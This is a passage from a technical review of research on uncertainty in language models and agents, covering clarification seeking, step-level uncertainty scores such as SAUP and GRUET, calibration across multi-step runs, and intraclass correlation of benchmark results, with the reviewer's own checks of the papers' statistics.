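Answers usually come with explanations, which entropy doesn't reflect. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, use those explanations to diagnose the cause of the uncertainty without changing the request. One of their questions is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. In some answers the model names Arthur Meighen and mentions that he took office in July, while in others it names Robert Borden and mentions that he served until July. The model evidently knows the facts but interprets "in 1920" differently from one answer to another.

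The method collects ten answers to each question and keeps the questions whose answers have an entropy above 0.89. A second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, then reads the question and all ten answers and attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. The prompt presents the answers as coming from a person called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

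Nan and colleagues had no correct labels to compare with these diagnoses, so they clarified every question, collected ten new answers and measured how far the entropy fell. If the diagnoses are right, the entropy should fall most for the questions labelled ambiguous.

| Fall in entropy after clarification | Ambiguous question | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama3-8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
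| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order is as predicted in all four rows, and it stayed the same when Llama3-8B diagnosed its own answers. So the labels contain some information about the cause. But the table contradicts Nan and colleagues' claim that clarification has little effect on knowledge gaps. For Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, clarification removed more than half the entropy of the supposed knowledge gaps.

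Part of each fall may come from how Nan and colleagues selected the questions. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%. About 12% of ten-answer samples would split 6–4 or 5–5 by chance, which is enough to pass the threshold if entropy is measured in bits. The next ten answers would have an average entropy of 0.64 bits, about a third lower, even without clarification. Asking the original questions again would have measured this effect, but Nan and colleagues report no such control. The effect should apply to all three labels, so the differences between columns are better evidence than the falls. For GPT-3.5 on OpenBookQA, the largest difference is only 4 points.

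The second model also identifies the missing knowledge. Nan and colleagues searched the web for the concept it identified and added a short passage about it to the question. On the uncertain physics questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, but Llama3-8B's rose only from 28.3% to 34.8%. They didn't compare these passages with ones retrieved by searching for the question itself, so it is unclear how much identifying the concept contributed.

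They also examined 40 of the uncertain physics and chemistry questions by hand. The model still got 23 wrong after receiving the passage, usually through faulty logic or calculation. In its answers to one acid-base problem, the model confused moles with concentrations, made arithmetic errors or misused a formula. "Knowledge gap" is a poor label for this mix of errors, since a reference text won't correct the arithmetic.

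### A separate score for the request

Collecting ten answers at every step of a long task would take a lot of time and compute. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) instead asks the agent to write down two scores at each step. Request uncertainty, u, runs from 0, when the goal is fully specified, to 1, when critical details are missing. Action confidence, c, is the agent's estimate of how likely its next action is to help. If u is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification.

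The distinction is useful because a single low confidence score could mean that the task is hard or that the customer left something out, and only the second is a reason to ask her for more information. But c still combines the model's lack of knowledge with uncertainty about the environment.

Matsnev tested the method on tasks in a simulated online shop (WebShop) and a simulated household (ALFWorld). He made half of the requests incomplete, for instance by deleting a product's colour or changing "put a mug on the desk" to "put a mug somewhere". When the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and continued. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, attempted 100 tasks from each environment once.

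The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests) and recall (the share of incomplete requests it asked about). The averages below cover the five models. The last row shows how an agent that always asked would score if exactly half the requests were incomplete.

| Method | Household F1 | Household accuracy | Shop F1 | Shop accuracy |
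|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.39 | 58% | 0.18 | 32% |
| One score, kept in the agent's history | 0.50 | 63% | 0.21 | 29% |
| Separate request score | 0.68 | 68% | 0.46 | 49% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

On the household tasks, the separate score raised F1 by 73% over the plain single score and by 36% over the version kept in the history, but always asking would have done almost as well on F1. The separate score's 68% accuracy is more convincing, since always asking gets only 50%. On the shopping tasks, the separate score did worse than always asking on F1 and no better on accuracy.

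The averages hide large differences between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 reached 72% accuracy and an F1 of 0.76, while GPT-OSS-120B had an accuracy of only 21%. GPT-OSS-120B's precision and recall imply that it asked for clarification on roughly a quarter of the incomplete requests and more than 80% of the complete ones. Perhaps it treated a missing colour or size as a sign that the customer had no preference, while a detailed request left it uncertain whether a product matched.

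The gains may also come from the instructions rather than from having two scores. All the agents could ask for clarification, but only the prompt with the separate score instructed the agent to be meticulous about missing details and required it to ask above a threshold. A fair test would give the same instructions to an agent with one score.

Matsnev also reports that extra scores distract agents from their tasks. Across five sets of tasks, average success fell from 28.6% with the plain single score to 27.8% with the history and 27.0% with the separate request score. He attributes the final drop of 0.8 points to the longer prompt. But with about 2,500 runs per method, the standard error of that difference is around 1.3 points if the runs are treated as independent, so the drop could easily be noise. Some individual drops were larger, such as GPT-5.1's fall from 32.1% to 19.2% on simulated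 websites.

### Four-source profiles

Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, divide uncertainty more finely, into four scores. The model paraphrases a question, clarifies the paraphrase if necessary, answers it and then checks its answer. Many repetitions of this chain provide the data for:

- **Surface-form uncertainty:** the average difference in wording between the question and its paraphrases.
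- **Aleatoric uncertainty:** the average difference in meaning between each paraphrase and its clarification.
- **Epistemic uncertainty:** the entropy of the checked answers.
- **Operational uncertainty:** the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answers before and after checking, which should reflect slips in carrying out the reasoning.

Guo and colleagues tested whether each score could identify questions that a model answered correctly less than 70% of the time. They used three benchmarks and four small models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The average AUROCs were:

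| Score | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K (maths) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form | 0.514 | 0.611 | 0.504 |
| Aleatoric | 0.526 | 0.471 | 0.448 |
| Epistemic | 0.868 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Operational | 0.552 | 0.837 | 0.717 |

The aleatoric score predicted errors about as well as guessing on all three. Guo and colleagues suggest that the questions were too clear to contain much ambiguity, which is reasonable. But the test checks whether a score predicts errors, and a score can do that without identifying their source. The strong epistemic results show that models often get a question wrong when their answers to it disagree, whatever the reason.

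The two airline messages would get the same epistemic score, although the model lacks knowledge only in the basic economy case. For "move me to Friday", half of the chains would clarify the date as 12 June and half as 19 June. Each chain would then answer consistently, so the checked answers would split evenly and the epistemic score would be one bit. The basic economy question would also score one bit. The aleatoric score might separate the two messages, but it measures how much the clarification changes the question, not the answer.

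The operational score is also incomplete, because it can be 0 even when every chain changes its answer during checking. If five chains switch from yes to no and five switch from no to yes, the overall proportions stay the same.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty can pass from one stage to the next and that their scores may not fully separate the sources. They also use the profiles to choose a model or uncertainty measure for a task, and report better results than with simpler selection methods. A profile can be useful for this choice even if its scores don't accurately measure the sources they are named after.

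### Are "aleatoric" and "epistemic" usable categories?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty doesn't suit agents that converse with people.

Their first objection is that the definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose a model has narrowed an airline's policy down to two possibilities, that it always allows changes or that it never does. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, it is at its maximum, because the two predict opposite answers. If it means the number of possibilities left, it is close to its minimum. Under a third definition, based on how far the question lies from the training data, we can't tell whether it is high or low without more information.

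They also cite experiments in which measures of the two kinds of uncertainty ranked cases almost identically. Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods for image classifiers and similar models. Measures this closely correlated are of little use for telling the two kinds apart, even if the concepts are sound.

The objection most specific to agents is that they can ask follow-up questions. The uncertainty in "move me to Friday" counts as aleatoric because training can't remove it. Asking the user could reduce it, which makes it epistemic, but if the agent decides not to ask, it becomes irreducible again. Kirchhof and colleagues follow two engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), who concluded that the label depends on what the person building the model intends to reduce.

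The best reply is in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), which keeps the distinction but doesn't define it by reducibility. In its main example, a hidden fact has two equally likely values, and the training data contain no information about it. More data of the same kind leave the uncertainty at one bit, but a single observation from outside the range of those data reveals the fact. The uncertainty is still epistemic, because someone who knew the fact would have none.

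The paper concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what data someone can obtain. It proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more samples of the same kind can remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data can remove. Under this scheme, the uncertainty in the Friday request belongs in the last category throughout the conversation, whether or not the agent decides to ask the customer, because she knows the date.

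This answers the objection about follow-up questions well, but it moves the Friday request out of the category in which Hou and colleagues put it. Other papers also make the label depend on the assumptions of the analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random in most analyses but predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes two classes that overlap when a model sees one feature and separate when it also sees a second.

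Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms are useful for some purposes, such as choosing training data, if researchers define them, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Calling an agent's uncertainty "epistemic" is useful if the label is accompanied by the source that could supply the missing information, such as the customer, the policy document or further training. Otherwise, a developer can't tell from the label what to do.

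### When a question helps

The entropy split can help an agent decide whether to ask a clarifying question. I(Y;C) is the average reduction in entropy from learning the clarification, so it measures how much a question would help if the customer can answer it. For "move me to Friday", I(Y;C) is one bit. For the basic economy question it is zero, and the agent should read the policy instead. For the bag question, asking would remove one bit and leave half a bit on average, which the agent could remove by looking up the price of a checked bag.

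A missing detail isn't always worth asking about. If the airline has no flights on either Friday, the agent's answer is the same for both dates and the mutual information is 0, even though the request is ambiguous. An agent that follows Matsnev's instructions would probably ask anyway, because his score depends on whether the customer left out a preference, not on whether that preference affects the result.

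The customer may also be unable to answer. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. Users can usually explain what they want done, but they may not know every detail the agent needs, and too many questions can make them give up. Some agents ask poor questions. In a study that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, people rated only 53% of the models' follow-up questions as helpful. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5, recognised ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

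The agent can check the database to see whether the flight on 12 June still has seats, but another passenger may take the last one before the agent books it. The agent cannot resolve this uncertainty by asking the customer.

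## At which steps does uncertainty arise, and how does it accumulate?

An agent's uncertainty changes during a run. Asking a customer which Friday she means removes some of it, while a contradictory search result or an unfamiliar fare rule adds more. To follow these changes, researchers score the uncertainty of each step and then combine the scores into one for the whole run, which is the harder task.

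### The chain rule for a run

Oh and colleagues give a general formulation. At turn i, the agent takes an action A_i, such as a tool call or a question, and receives an observation O_i from a tool or a user. The environment state E_i contains the conversation so far and the current database, which the agent can see only through its tools. The action depends on the previous state and observation, written together as H_i. The new observation depends on the action and the updated state. The uncertainty U of a run with T turns is then

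U(run) = U(E₀,O₀) + Σ_i [U(A_i | H_i) + U(O_i | A_i,E_i)],

where i goes from 1 to T. The first term covers the task and the user's opening message. Inside the brackets are the agent's contribution at each turn and the contribution of whatever tools and users return.

The formula follows from the chain rule for entropy. The probability of two events both occurring is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X). The same step works for any number of events.

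Suppose a customer mentions her fare class in half of all runs, which gives one bit of entropy. If she mentions it, the agent always refuses the change. If she doesn't, the agent looks up the reservation half the time and changes the flight the other half, so its action has one bit of entropy in those runs, or half a bit averaged over all runs. The total is 1.5 bits. The three possible sequences have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and computing their entropy directly also gives 1.5 bits.

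This separates, at each turn, the variation due to the agent from the variation due to its surroundings, but it doesn't measure the agent's ignorance. A look-up in a fixed database contributes no variation even if the agent has no idea what it will find, because the action and the database's contents determine the reply.

Like variation between runs, total uncertainty isn't necessarily higher when runs fail. Oh and colleagues list a related open problem: high uncertainty at a step can mean either that the agent doesn't know what to do or that several actions are equally good.

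### Measurements on τ²-bench

Oh and colleagues tested three simple scores on τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench. One is the average improbability of the tokens the agent wrote, another is the average entropy of its token probabilities, and the third is the confidence it stated. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether a run succeeds:

| Agent and tasks | Success rate | Token improbability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
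|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Only GPT-4.1's scores on the telecom tasks had a statistically significant correlation with the outcome. Kimi-K2.5 rarely failed on those tasks, so its AUROCs there depend on only a few failed runs.

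All three scores average the agent's own uncertainty and leave out the observations, so the experiment doesn't test the full formula. Testing it would require the probabilities of everything a user or tool might return, which nobody knows. Oh and colleagues tried using the agent's model to estimate how probable the user's messages were, but the estimates differed markedly from the probabilities given by the simulated user's own model. The agent's model is therefore a poor guide to the user's uncertainty. With a human customer, there would be no true probabilities to check the estimates against.

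Tracking the average over a run didn't help much either. On the telecom tasks, the agent's uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. Perhaps an agent that has settled on a wrong plan finds its next steps easy to choose.

Finding the steps where a run goes wrong requires labels for individual steps, and few benchmarks have them. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 benchmarks and found that only four evaluate every turn.

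### SAUP: giving some steps more weight

A plain average treats all steps alike. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, instead give more weight to steps at which the agent seems to have strayed from the question. SAUP, one of the baselines in the MATU experiments, works as follows:

1. Calculate the uncertainty U_i of each step from the average log probability of the tokens in the agent's thought and action.
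2. Measure how far the run so far has moved from the question, and how far the action is from the observation it produced. Both distances come from a small language model trained to find answers in passages.
3. Turn the distances into a weight W_i. The simple version adds them. The preferred version uses a hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from a series of measurements. Here the states are "correct", "moderately deviated" and "highly deviated".
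4. Combine the N steps with

U_agent = √((1/N) Σ_i (W_i U_i)²).

Squaring gives large values more influence. Three steps with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.4, but the formula gives 0.49 when every weight is 1. Doubling the weight of the last step raises the result to 0.94, while doubling the weight of the first raises it only to 0.53.

The weights therefore do little to expose confident mistakes. Suppose the third step is far off course, with a weight of 3, but the agent's uncertainty about it is only 0.05. The run scores 0.18, less than the 0.20 it would get if the third step were on course and as uncertain as the other two. Yet Zhao and colleagues introduce the problem with an example of a confident mistake, in which an agent decides that a security recording is admissible in court without considering privacy law.

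The formula also doesn't accumulate uncertainty across steps, although its full name includes the word "propagation". It divides by the number of steps, so a run of thirty steps scores no higher than a run of three if every step has the same weight and uncertainty.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on question-answering agents that could search Wikipedia or Google, using Llama 3 and GPT-4o. The largest improvement in AUROC they reported over existing methods was 20%. Training the hidden Markov model requires examples in which people have labelled how far each step deviates.

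### GRUET: branches of reasoning

SAUP uses only what the agent wrote. GRUET also samples what the agent might have written at each turn, and it needs no labelled examples. *GRUET* describes giving the model the same history again and having it write 14 alternative chains of reasoning, each ending in a proposed action. The software doesn't carry out these proposals, so sampling doesn't repeat actions such as cancelling a customer's ticket.

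The 15 chains form a graph in which each reasoning step and each proposed action is a node, with an arrow to whatever follows it. Two reasoning steps merge into one node if a classifier judges that each implies the other, and two actions merge if their embeddings are similar enough. Each node v gets a value b(v), which is higher when the model's token probabilities were more evenly spread in the most uncertain parts of the text.

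To measure the graph's complexity, GRUET passes these values along the arrows:

t(v) = b(v) + 0.1 Σ t(u), and complexity = 0.1 Σ t(a).

The first sum covers the nodes u with an arrow to v, and the second covers all the distinct actions a. Suppose there are only three chains, each with one reasoning step and one action, and every node has a value of 1:

| The three chains | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Same reasoning, same action | 0.11 |
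| Different reasoning, same action | 0.13 |
| Different reasoning, different actions | 0.33 |

In this example, the score depends mostly on how many different actions the model proposes. Along any one path, a node's influence shrinks tenfold with each arrow between it and the end, so the early steps of a long chain of reasoning should matter little. Counting distinct actions might work nearly as well as the score, but the sensitivity tests didn't compare the two. They varied only the number of samples, the threshold for merging actions, the temperature and the share of turns used.

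The main version of GRUET averages the complexity over all turns. The tests used nine Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models and five coding benchmarks, with the larger models on SWE-bench and the smaller ones on easier tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.584 for semantic entropy, the best of ten baselines. Semantic entropy groups a model's answers by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups.

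A cheaper version uses only the first turn. The AUROCs for the two versions were:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5, all turns | Qwen3.5, first turn | Gemma 4, all turns | Gemma 4, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Spider (database queries) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
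| NL2Bash (shell commands) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The paper calls the two versions comparable. That is roughly true for shell commands, but on SWE-bench Lite the first turn of the Qwen3.5 models predicted failure no better than chance. Those runs last about 40 turns, and most of the useful information evidently comes later. Collecting it takes a lot of computation, because 14 extra chains per turn add up to 560 over a 40-turn run.

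The margin over the baselines may also be somewhat inflated. The recommended threshold for merging actions, 0.7, was chosen based on performance on the same benchmarks, and the Qwen3.5 results on SWE-bench were sensitive to it. A 17-point lead could shrink on new tasks but is unlikely to disappear.

### What an average over turns assumes

*GRUET* starts from the conjecture that uncertainty accumulates over a run, but averaging uncertainty scores across turns gives every turn equal weight and ignores their order. If 39 turns score 0.1 and one scores 1, the average is about 0.12, the same as if every turn had scored 0.12. Yet the one uncertain turn might be the one in which the agent cancelled a ticket.

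Averaging only the most uncertain quarter of the turns keeps such peaks visible, giving 0.19 for the first run and 0.12 for the second. In the tests, this usually did about as well as averaging all the turns, and neither rule was consistently better.

In the SWE-bench runs of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, failed runs tended to score higher on uncertainty than successful ones, particularly in the first tenth and the last quarter of the run. This is some evidence about where uncertainty arises, though it comes from one model. This pattern is distinct from the early token differences between repeated runs, many of which are harmless.

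GRUET resamples the agent's reasoning but not the tools' replies, so it leaves out uncertainty about what tools will return, as do the simple scores on τ²-bench. Its score can rank runs by risk, but it is not a probability, so it can't be read as a particular run's chance of success.

### Why good confidence at each step isn't enough

A natural way to estimate the chance that a run succeeds is to multiply the agent's confidence at each step. Suppose a booking takes two steps, both of which must succeed, and each fails in ten out of 100 runs. Multiplication gives an 81% chance of success, which is right if the steps are independent. But 90 runs succeed if both steps fail in the same ten runs, and only 80 succeed if they fail in different runs.

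If a run has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, and every step must succeed for the run to succeed, the overall success rate can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if all the failures occur in the same tenth of runs, 35% (0.9¹⁰) if the steps fail independently, and 0% if each step fails in a different tenth of runs. In all three cases, an agent that states 90% confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated at each step.

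Lin and colleagues prove the general point, that calibration at each step doesn't imply calibration for the whole run. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁))√(p₂(1−p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their results. At 90% each, this is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, and ρ can range from −1/9 to 1.

For longer runs, the correct factor at step k is q_k, the chance that the step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Multiplying these conditional chances always gives the right answer. Lin and colleagues show how far q_k can be from the step's overall success rate, p_k:

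q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1−p_k)) √((1−R_{k−1})/R_{k−1}).

R_{k−1} is the chance that every earlier step succeeded, and ρ_k is the correlation between that event and success at step k. For a step with a 90% success rate and a correlation of 0.1, q_k is 0.91 if 90% of runs have been free of errors so far, and 0.99 if only 10% have. The same correlation adds nine times as much to the success rate in the second case because the few error-free runs are an unusual group.

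If one error makes another more likely, errors concentrate in fewer runs, so the share of runs that succeed is higher than the product of the steps' success rates.

Lin and colleagues found this pattern in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the remaining plan of a built-in expert planner. If errors at different steps were independent, multiplying the success rates of Qwen3.5-9B's first 20 steps would give the share of runs with no errors by then. The product was 49%, but the actual share was 62%. After 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

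Some of this correlation comes from differences between tasks, since an agent tends to get every step right on an easy task. Across all runs, the correlation between whether a step was correct and whether all earlier steps were correct was 0.079. Among repeats of the same game, it fell to 0.035, though stricter definitions of a correct step gave correlations between 0.18 and 0.40.

Multiplying an agent's stated confidence across steps also compounds any overconfidence. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of four independent steps but succeeds at each 85% of the time, the product of its stated confidences is 81%, while its true chance of succeeding at all four is 52%. Lin and colleagues tested chains of four unrelated maths or trivia questions and found average calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the products. In the one condition where errors were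 clearly correlated, overconfidence shifted the product by 0.468, while the correlation shifted it by only 0.048.

Agents can also often recover from a failed step by repeating a tool call or revising a plan. When they do, the product of the step results no longer determines the outcome of the run.

### Checking forecasts during a run

One way around the multiplication problem is to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole run is to succeed, and to compare those forecasts with the final outcomes. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for this called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. It sorts the forecasts from every checkpoint into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of those checkpoints that belong to successful runs:

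TC-ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) |success rate_m − average forecast_m|.

Here n_m is the number of checkpoints in bin m and n is the total number of checkpoints. A score of 0 is perfect. Computing the score requires only the final outcome of each run, not labels for individual steps.

Pooling all the checkpoints can hide errors that cancel across steps, a drawback that Lin and colleagues stress. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 60% chance of success, and 70 of its 100 runs succeed. Fifty runs are still going at step 6, and 20 of those succeed. The forecast is therefore 10 points too low at step 1 and 20 points too high at step 6. Pooling the two steps gives 90 successes out of 150, or exactly 60%, so TC-ECE is 0.

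They therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap at each step, which is the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step. They compare the agent with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone. The baseline can't use the run's final length, which isn't known until the run ends.

The experiments used four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles, in at most six steps. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B attempted ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The table compares the agents' forecasts with the baseline for the three models that have complete figures:

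| Model and tasks | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number was much better on both measures. Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed, so they ranked runs worse than chance. For Qwen2.5-32B, the differences were too uncertain to show which was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step number did, but their TC-ECE was 0.248, more than 0.2 worse than the baseline's. So stated confidence can contain information that the step number lacks, but whether it does depends on the model and task.

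The step number works well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early. With Qwen3.5-9B, the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. The baseline has an advantage because it learns from labelled runs and the agents' forecasts don't. But adjusting Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts with labelled runs mainly corrected their probabilities, cutting TC-ECE to 0.008. It did little to help them distinguish success from failure, raising AUROC only to 0.549.

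All four models became more overconfident towards the end of their runs, which the pooled scores don't show. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Qwen3.5-9B's went from 12 points too low over the first ten steps to 42 points too high over the last ten, and Llama-3.1-8B's went from 30 points too high to 83. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts also started too high and got worse, though it had only 13 late checkpoints. The error of a forecast that never changes would move in the same direction, as in the example above, because the runs still going at a late step are mostly the ones in trouble. The agents evidently didn't lower their forecasts enough to allow for this.

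Agents' stated confidence often gave little warning of errors early in a run. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first one came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. Average stated confidence in that action was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of the Qwen runs and 8% of the Llama runs succeeded.

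Lin and colleagues attribute the lower success rate of runs with an error to the steps spent undoing its effects. Their figures imply that Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in about 78% of the runs without an error, a much higher rate than in runs with one. But harder tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures, and the comparison doesn't separate this explanation from theirs.

Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to stop an agent should depend on how much an intervention would improve the expected result compared with letting the agent continue. Even an accurate forecast of failure isn't enough to make that decision. Two runs can have the same 40% chance of failing when one agent is about to open the wrong file, which it can close, and the other is about to email the wrong customer, which it can't undo.

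## How much score variation comes from tasks, repeated runs and scaffolds?

An agent's benchmark score can change when an evaluator repeats the runs, chooses other tasks or puts the same model in a different scaffold. An evaluator who knows how much each contributes to the variation can judge which conclusions a score supports and whether to spend more runs on new tasks, repeats or other scaffolds.

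### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Here σ_b² is the between-task variance and σ_w² is the within-task variance, the two terms of the law of total variance. The ICC is 1 when the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 when it has the same chance of success on every task. Agents A and B from the earlier three-task example have ICCs of 0.67 and 0. Mustahsan and colleagues took the measure from psychology and medicine, where researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements of the same person agree.

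Estimating the ICC takes at least two runs per task. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases (16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user). Automated checks decided whether each run passed:

| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test cases | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

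The calculation below uses their counts but is not theirs:

1. Find the within-task variance. A case with c passes in five runs has a sample variance of c(5−c)/20, which is 0.2 for one or four passes, 0.3 for two or three, and 0 otherwise. The average over the 32 cases is 0.128.
2. Find the variance of the 32 success rates, which is 0.100.
3. Subtract the part of that variance that is only luck. Five runs give a noisy estimate of each success rate, which adds 0.128/5 to the spread. The between-task variance is therefore 0.100 − 0.026 = 0.074.
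4. Divide: 0.074/(0.074 + 0.128) = 0.37.

Leaving out step 3 would give 0.44. The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues print omits this step, which makes the ICC too high when there are few runs. On the hardest questions in their study, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.43 with two runs per question, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. They attribute the decline to regression to the mean and conclude that complex reasoning tasks need at least 32 runs. But the missing correction would produce nearly the same decline by itself. If the 64-run figures are right, the formula should give about 0.48 with two runs and 0.35 with eight. A corrected estimate from a few runs would still be noisy, but it wouldn't be too high on average.

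### GAIA and FRAMES

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA questions require reasoning and tools and are divided into three levels, while FRAMES questions require combining several documents. They used all 165 GAIA validation questions but only 50 of the 824 in FRAMES. The table shows results for two models with web search. Its last column is calculated from the published figures.

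| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.063 |
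| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.089 |

On level 3, repeated runs of the same question disagreed more often for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, and GPT-5's within-task variance was twice as high. GPT-4o failed nearly every time, which left little room for disagreement. GPT-5's ICC is also twice GPT-4o's, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent. Its ICC is higher because it reliably solved some questions and never solved others, which gave it a between-task variance of 0.160, compared with 0.019 for GPT-4o. On the outcome consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, 1 minus four times the within-task variance, GPT-4o would score 0.83 and GPT-5 would score 0.62.

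Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it. That rule would reject some obvious improvements. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, so its ICC is 1. An update then gives it a 50% chance of solving each task it used to fail. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 75% and it does no worse on any task, but its ICC falls to 0.33. Their other recommendation, to report the within-task variance next to the accuracy and the ICC, avoids this problem.

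Some of the within-task variance here comes from sources other than the agents. A language model graded the answers, and searches that took more than 120 seconds counted as failures, so an inconsistent grader or a slow server would also lower the ICC.

### An ICC from published scores

Evaluators often publish only the overall score of each run, but those scores can be enough to estimate the ICC roughly. In the 60,000-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies a mean within-task variance of about 0.11. The agent DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, so its total variance was 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. Within-task variance would then be about half of the total, and the ICC about 0.5. Bjarnason and colleagues did not do this calculation.

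The estimate also applies a typical standard deviation to one particular agent, so it needs a check. The same agent solved 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts and 47.1% in none, which leaves 37.4% with mixed results. Each mixed task has a sample variance of 0.2 or 0.3, as in step 1 above. The mean within-task variance must therefore be between 0.075 and 0.112, or between a third and a half of the total. "About half" is at the top of that range, and the ICC could be as high as 0.67.

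### Generalizability theory

The ICC separates the variance due to tasks from the variance due to everything else. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends this to several sources of variance at once. It comes from educational testing, where a pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the topic and the examiner.

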